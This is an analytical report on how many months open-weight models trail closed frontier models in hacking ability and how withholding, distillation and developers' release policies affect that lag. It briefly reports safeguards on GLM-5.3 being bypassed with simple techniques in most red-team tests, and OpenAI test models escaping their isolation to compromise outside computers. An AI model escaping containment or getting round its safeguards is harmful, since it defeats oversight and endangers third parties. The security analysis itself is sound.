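*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that models must break into step by step. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly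 shorter.

Two other methods give similar results. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by how long a person would need to do the hardest hacking tasks each model could manage, and put open-weight models 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI built a separate cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses that index to place Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

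The lag is also longer for at least one skill besides hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Where to start and stop the clock

All of these measurements start when a closed model became available, but its developer had the capability before that. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored slightly above o3 on Epoch AI's index. The delay between o3 and K2.5 depends on which event starts the clock:

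| Clock starts when OpenAI ... | Date | Delay until Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| finished o3 privately | Not public | More than 403 days |
| announced o3 | 20 December 2024 | 403 days |
| released o3 | 16 April 2025 | 286 days |

Each day a developer keeps a finished model in-house adds a day to the lag. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 sixty days before selling it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 124 days behind at launch instead of 64. Raschka notes that developers may have reached their scores earlier with private models, but outsiders rarely learn when.

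The delay also depends on which closed model the open-weight one is said to have matched. The 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 start in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. The full o1 followed on 17 December, and R1 roughly matched it in mathematics in DeepSeek's own tests. Counted from that release, the delay was only 34 days.

The end date also varies, because a lab can offer or announce a model before it publishes the weights. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before its weights were out. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. In the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. This delay may explain part of the six-to-seven-month gap on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026),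 in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months before, which suggests that they measured the gap to October. If so, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when Zhipu announced it.

### Why the figures do not transfer to withheld models

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. Epoch AI counts only those with enough public test results, and warns that leading developers do not always release their strongest models. Both calculations therefore leave out models kept in-house, however far ahead they are. An open-weight developer can match every model on sale and still be several months behind the best private one.

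The missing access should also lengthen the lag, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. Kimi K3 is some evidence of this. It was 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, when the US and UK safety institutes tested it on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

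Distillation could explain the contrast. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced offensive hacking, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill and many of ordinary programming. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 could therefore match Western models on standard benchmarks without acquiring their deeper ability to exploit flaws.

Moonshot may simply have trained less for hacking, however. Training after the base model is built can add a lot, as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows. Zhipu wrote that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. But Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling US models' cyber skills, and distilled answers would be used in post-training, so GLM-5.3 does not prove that a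 developer can make such gains without distillation.

### Two restricted models

The best test of whether withholding works is a capability that its owner announced but kept from the public. Anthropic has announced two such capabilities and given both only to selected users.

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had anything similar, and the selected users who had access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. On 29 September, Anthropic conceded that comparable models had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help.

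Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which has an interest in warning about rivals that publish their weights. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

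The second model was Claude Mythos 5, released to vetted partners in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed AISI's hardest network.

| Restricted model | Open-weight counterpart | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, announced in August | 129 days, and longer to the weights |
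| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November | About 5 months |

These delays are about the same as the four to seven months AISI measured for hacking skills in closed models on general sale. That is surprising if access to outputs matters as much as the distillation argument implies. In July AISI had said its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, but those models did so after roughly the usual delay.

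One reason may be that Anthropic could restrict only its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI blocks many requests of this kind, so the release did not make the capability available to everyone. But it gave distillers a second model to query and showed that the capability did not depend on a secret known only to Anthropic.

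Two cases, both about hacking, are thin evidence. Anthropic also announced each model and described what it could do, so rivals knew the effort would be worthwhile. A developer that said nothing might keep a capability to itself for longer, and outsiders could not measure how long. The best example of a system with no outside access is IsoDDE, a drug-design system that rivals partly rebuilt in five months, but its owner had also published its results.

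For the public, GLM-5.3 was hardly late, because the closed models with the same capabilities refused to use them for ordinary customers. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. When a developer sells a closed model but blocks a skill, an open-weight model may be the first to give most people that skill.

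### Is the lag shrinking?

Researchers disagree, partly because they time different things. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and, most recently, agents that carry out long tasks. In each era, a closed developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out the method and catch up. The paper finds that open-weight models have taken half as long in each era as in the one before to match the closed model that began that era.

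Three eras give only two halvings, which is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's average gap also rose, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Both results can be true, because open-weight developers may match the first model of an era sooner while closed developers are already well past it. The cycle means that an average would understate the gap for a withheld model, because a breakthrough worth withholding would come at the start of a cycle, when the gap is widest.

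Computing power could widen the lag. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, and thought this was why the gap in ability had stayed fairly steady. It did not expect the gap in ability to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls held Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, said the gap might be growing. Companies with more computing power can also use more copies of their best models for their own research. In the longer run, Chinese developers could catch up if they rent or smuggle chips, or if China's own chip industry improves.

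Training for particular benchmarks makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Old benchmarks also hide the lag once every good model gets nearly full marks, so Cloutier and colleagues chose new benchmarks for each era.

The lag also depends on whether a few companies choose to publish their weights. Baidu switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, and the lag for Llama 3.1 405B was then only 71 days. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 only through an API, though the company reportedly plans to release open versions of its new models eventually.

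Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored slightly more on 5 February, so if Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, an open-weight model would have been about two months behind the closed ones. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot published twelve days after Muse Spark's release, was at least five months behind by the same rule. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights before K3.1 Pro and its predecessors, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93.

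## Can release policy plan for a rebuild?

A developer that withholds a dangerous capability usually expects others to recreate it, so withholding works best if the people at risk are ready when that happens. Recently, others have taken two to seven months, which is long enough for some preparations but far too short for others. A software company can often fix a known flaw within weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic had until recently allowed themselves several years to replace their own encryption.

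### Lag against preparation time

Let L be the lag in months between a developer gaining a capability and somebody publishing an equivalent that attackers can use. Let P be the preparation time, the months defenders need to fix whatever the capability could attack. If the defenders start work on the day the lag begins, and attackers can't get at the original, the defenders are exposed for

`exposure = max(0, P − L)`

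months. They are fully protected only if the lag is at least as long as the preparation. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 was four months, and seven is the upper end of its estimate for hacking skills. With those two lags, the exposure is:

| Preparation time | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
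| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

If the developer had published the weights on the first day, defenders would have been exposed for the full 3, 6 or 12 months they need. Withholding the weights removes L or P months of that exposure, whichever is shorter, so it helps even when the lag is shorter than the time defenders need. For defenders who need a year, a seven-month lag cuts the exposure from twelve months to five.

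The calculation assumes that defenders start preparing when the lag begins. If they first hear of the threat two months into a seven-month lag, a six-month preparation leaves them exposed for one month instead of none. A developer wastes part of the lag if it withholds a capability without telling anyone who could prepare for it.

Planning with the average lag also underestimates the risk. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be four months or seven, and defenders need six. The average lag of five and a half months suggests half a month of exposure. But a four-month lag leaves defenders exposed for two months and a seven-month lag for none, so the expected exposure is one month. A late rebuild can't make up for the damage done by an early one, so a cautious developer should plan with the shortest plausible lag.

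Withholding a capability also deprives honest users of it, so it makes sense only while the harm it prevents each month is greater than the benefit they lose. Withholding prevents much less harm once defenders are ready or somebody has published an equivalent. A developer should therefore decide in advance what would lead it to lift the restriction.

### What each choice slows

A developer can hold a capability back in several ways, which affect clean rebuilds and distillation differently. Some resemble what Sun did with Java.

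| Choice | Effect on a clean rebuild | Effect on distillation | Nearest equivalent at Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights private | Slight: rebuilders can't start from the model | Slight: distillers have to query the owner's computers | Closed source code, until OpenJDK |
| Limit access to selected users | Almost none | Strong | Control of the test kit |
| Hide reasoning traces | None | Moderate | None |
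| Publish less about methods | Moderate | Slight | None, since Sun published the specification |
| Delay release | Slight, unless rivals don't know the capability exists | Complete until release | None |
| License on restrictive terms | None | Moderate, mostly for companies within reach of US courts | Field-of-use limit |
| Release an open model | Speeds it up | Speeds it up | OpenJDK |

Sun could only restrict people who wanted something it had, such as its code, its test kit or the Java name. Access limits and licence terms for AI models have the same weakness, because a clean rebuild does not need outputs from the owner's model.

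Access limits work better when several developers enforce them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum.

Publishing less is the most direct way to slow a clean rebuild. Sun could hardly have done this, because programmers needed the specification to write Java programs. An AI developer has more freedom to do it, because its customers don't need to know how it trained the model. But the gain may be modest, since rivals rebuilt part of IsoDDE in five months even though Isomorphic Labs had disclosed almost nothing about the methods behind it. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from checking a developer's safety claims.

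A developer that releases an open model may reduce the demand for a rebuild, as OpenJDK did for Harmony. But rivals can distil that model or train it further, and the developer can't take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month.

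Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, so developers can instead try to limit what the model learns by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and one in which it failed on gpt-oss. Removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Nobody yet knows how well filtering could work for hacking, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

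They also discuss staged deployment, in which a developer gives people partial access before publishing the weights, so that it can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Zhipu did something similar when it let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 before the weights came out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies that cover a rival reaching a dangerous capability. Neither company's clauses on rivals give a date by which it expects this to happen.

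OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones, and ties safeguards to them. When it published the current version in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions:

1. OpenAI would first confirm rigorously that the risk had really changed.
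2. It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. One worry is that each developer could cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own. The clause limits this because OpenAI can invoke it only after an actual release, not merely because it expects a rival to catch up.

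The fourth condition is weak when the rival has published its weights. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether, so if OpenAI only has to be more protective than the rival, almost any safeguard on its own computers would qualify. The third condition therefore matters most, and it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of overall risk.

OpenAI is also revising the framework. In May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company considered the original version, written largely in 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own, and was preparing another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to prepare for "the same kind of development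 happening outside of OpenAI". In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says more about rivals. Earlier versions committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The current version, 3.4, has applied since July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Its appendix on competitors describes three situations:

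| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it does |
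| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

An open-weight rebuild would usually fall outside all three situations. The rebuilder would be close behind, so Anthropic would have no secure lead, and the rebuilder's safeguards would be weak, so Anthropic would have no strong standard to match. In its policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

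The first two promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. To qualify, a model would have to be able to replace Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Skill at hacking alone does not qualify, so the appendix would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

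For other cases the policy relies on marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that a developer's models add relatively little to the risk that other systems already pose. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and uses this argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the risk report.

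This makes the argument harder to use casually, but it doesn't specify when Anthropic should reassess. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when one of its own models poses significantly more risk. A rival's release doesn't trigger an extra analysis. With a four-month lag, an open-weight model could match a capability before the next regular report.

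The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed parts of the February rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Either company could plan for a rebuild without an exact forecast. For example, Anthropic could have written in April 2026 that it assumed an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear within four months, and that it would review the restrictions once an open-weight model completed AISI's 32-step attack. Outsiders could then have checked whether the assumption held and whether Anthropic carried out the review.

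### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic began by restricting a whole model and later restricted only certain uses. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected users. In June it sold Fable 5 to the public while limiting Mythos 5 to vetted partners, and in September it did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) counts Fable 5.1 among its "Mythos-class" models. By September, the public could therefore buy a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic was relying on safeguards to block access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

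Those safeguards depend partly on monitoring how customers use the model. Attackers sometimes steal a company's login details, which Anthropic says is hard to spot unless it can check traffic for unusual behaviour. But some business customers don't want Anthropic to keep any of their data. In September it announced a system, developed with more than 100 customers, that stores this data on cloud computers the customer controls. It planned to phase this in from the autumn, and eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until then, so monitoring of those customers was probably weaker during that period.

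OpenAI chose a similar arrangement. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. By its definition, such a model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and splitting a model this way lets a company earn money from most of it.

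The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders a little over four months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. The selected users found thousands of vulnerabilities, but somebody still has to repair each one, and every affected organisation has to install the repair.

On 27 August, 142 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare. These organisations were evidently still not ready, so P for them was longer than four and a half months. By the test above, withholding Mythos Preview shortened the time they were exposed but did not eliminate it, and it probably helped large software companies more than small hospitals.

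Selling Fable may also have shortened the next lag. Its answers gave distillers examples of advanced programming. In OpenAI's distillation experiment, a student model trained only on permitted work became better at exploiting browser flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 after about five months, but no public evidence shows how much Fable's answers contributed.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December

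In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put none at risk.

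Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing was nearly ideal because the industry was already replacing its older public-key encryption and still considering new schemes such as HAWK. Green argued that if AI finds the weak schemes before anyone depends on them, people can have more confidence in the ones that survive.

In December, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery without publishing their methods. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and did not say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum"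 standards, which rest on different mathematics.

Unlike in July, these weaknesses were in cryptography that people were already using. Defenders had to replace working systems, not just drop a proposal, and until they had done so, a published method would have helped attackers most. So the principle that publication should wait until defenders have had time to act can explain both decisions.

The companies also brought forward their own move to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That gives them at most about seven months from the statement. This is the closest either company has come to publishing a preparation time, though they did not say they had based it on an estimate of when rivals would find the same weaknesses.

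The statement clearly allows for the possibility that rivals will make similar discoveries. It notes that American labs are not the only research labs, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making them. Two companies also found weaknesses separately within a few months, which is a reason to think a third could.

Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro compares open-weight models with models on sale, but the week's cryptography discoveries came from unreleased models. Suppose the companies released those models on 5 February 2027, two months after the statement. With a four-month lag, open-weight developers would match the models' skill in cryptography on 5 June, a few weeks before the companies have to finish their own move. With a seven-month lag, they would do so on 5 September, about two months after the end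 of the move. So the two companies could finish just in time or slightly late, and banks and public agencies that take longer would be worse off.

This case differs from Mythos in how the secret could leak. A hacking skill is spread through a model's weights, so copying it takes either the weights or a lot of training. A mathematical attack may fit in a short document, which a single leak could reveal in full. But nobody can distil an attack from a model that refuses to describe it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the company's blocks to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The blocks slow people who would use Claude to search for such attacks, including honest cryptographers of the kind Green had in mind, but don't affect anyone using an open-weight model.

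Warning defenders also helped rivals a little. The statement doesn't name an algorithm, but advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests which older algorithms to examine. The companies could not have avoided this entirely, because people won't replace their encryption years early without being told why. A developer in this position has to weigh the preparation a warning prompts against the months it may save rivals.

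### Does refusal encourage rebuilding?

People who can't buy a product on acceptable terms have a reason to make their own. Rubin at Google had planned for that while still negotiating with Sun. AI customers have similar motives. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter that more than 200 organisations signed in July, says that customers want to control their own data and avoid depending on a single provider. The US order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June must have made that concern more pressing abroad.

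The Java case supports this only in part. Apache's volunteers began writing Harmony before Sun had refused them anything. AI developers also rebuild capabilities that anyone can buy, because they want to sell or publish their own. Selling a capability widely would therefore not remove the motive to rebuild it, and would give developers outputs to distil.

A refusal probably affects who supports the rebuild more than whether it happens. A foreign hospital that can't get Mythos to check its systems may welcome an open-weight substitute, even if it would have preferred to buy a supervised service from Anthropic. Giving vetted defenders in more countries access would reduce that demand without putting the model on general sale.

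### Would open release protect more people?

The letter's main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. The letter also argues that many teams can find and repair flaws in parallel if they all have the model, and that a few closed models are single points of failure that intruders can breach. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI nevertheless restricted Astra's hacking abilities weeks later.

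The calculation from earlier shows how strong this argument has to be. Publishing the weights at once gives up the lag, so defenders are exposed for as long as they need to prepare with an open model. Under withholding they are exposed for their slower preparation time minus the lag. Publishing is better only if

`P(open) < P(restricted) − L`

If defenders need 12 months to prepare while a model is restricted and the lag is four months, publishing the weights reduces their exposure only when it cuts their preparation time below eight months, or by more than a third. With a seven-month lag, it has to cut that time below five months, or by more than half. If they need six months and the lag is seven, withholding the weights already leaves them no exposure, so publishing can't improve on it.

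The letter gives no figures for how much faster defenders work with open weights. The gain is probably largest for organisations that a closed developer would never select as partners. But a restricted model also helps defenders prepare faster, as the vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview show, without giving attackers the same model on the same day. For frontier hacking skills, the case for a short restriction looks stronger. The case for open release improves once a comparable open-weight model exists, because attackers can already use that one.

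The letter's signatories have a stronger case about risks inside closed developers. In July, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards broke out of the systems meant to isolate them and compromised computers at Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. The models caused harm outside the company even though outsiders could not use them. Withholding a model protects the public only if its developer can contain it, which costs money. According to eWeek, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

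### If somebody else will release it anyway

A developer that publishes four months before a rival releases something equivalent gives attackers four months they would not otherwise have had. Those months are the marginal risk of going first, and predicting the rival's release does not reduce them. Developers sometimes overlook this risk when they argue that holding back is pointless because a rival will soon publish. OpenAI's clause avoids the mistake by requiring a rival's actual release.

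The argument for release is stronger after a rebuild. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, withholding an equally capable model from ordinary customers protected them much less, and selling it with working safeguards added little risk. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after other developers had published larger models, and found little sign of misuse.

A release still adds real risk if it is cheaper to run or needs less expertise than an equally capable rival model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. So there can be a second delay between the first open-weight rebuild and a version that runs on an ordinary person's computer. Attackers can rent larger machines in the meantime, so this delay mostly holds back people with little money or skill.

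Marginal risk analysis also has a problem that no single developer can solve. If six companies each release a dangerous model, each can be right that its own contribution is small given the other five, while the total risk keeps growing. In its policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and concludes that it can't commit to the safest standard alone. But the policy also requires Anthropic to say so when it considers its models a significant risk in absolute terms, so its assessment at least covers more than marginal risk.

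### Adapting during the lag

A head start of months helps only if people use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short time in which AI helps defenders more than it will later. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants public money for cybersecurity and access to advanced AI for defenders.

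Preparation of this kind helps however a rival obtained the capability. A hospital that has patched its software and tightened its logins is safer whether attackers use a distilled model, a stolen one or a clean-room rebuild.

Improving security is slow. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as problems that have lasted for decades, and a lag of four to seven months is too short to fix them. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a warning in June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies told company boards that they had to be confident their security controls would work in a real incident, and that just having controls was not enough.

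Defenders can make the best use of a short lag by doing the urgent work first. A power company with six months might repair the systems reachable from the internet, test its backups, and leave internal office software for later. Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a similar approach to their encryption, moving critical systems first. Developers can help by telling defenders what the new capability can attack, giving them early access to it, and saying how long they expect the restriction to last.
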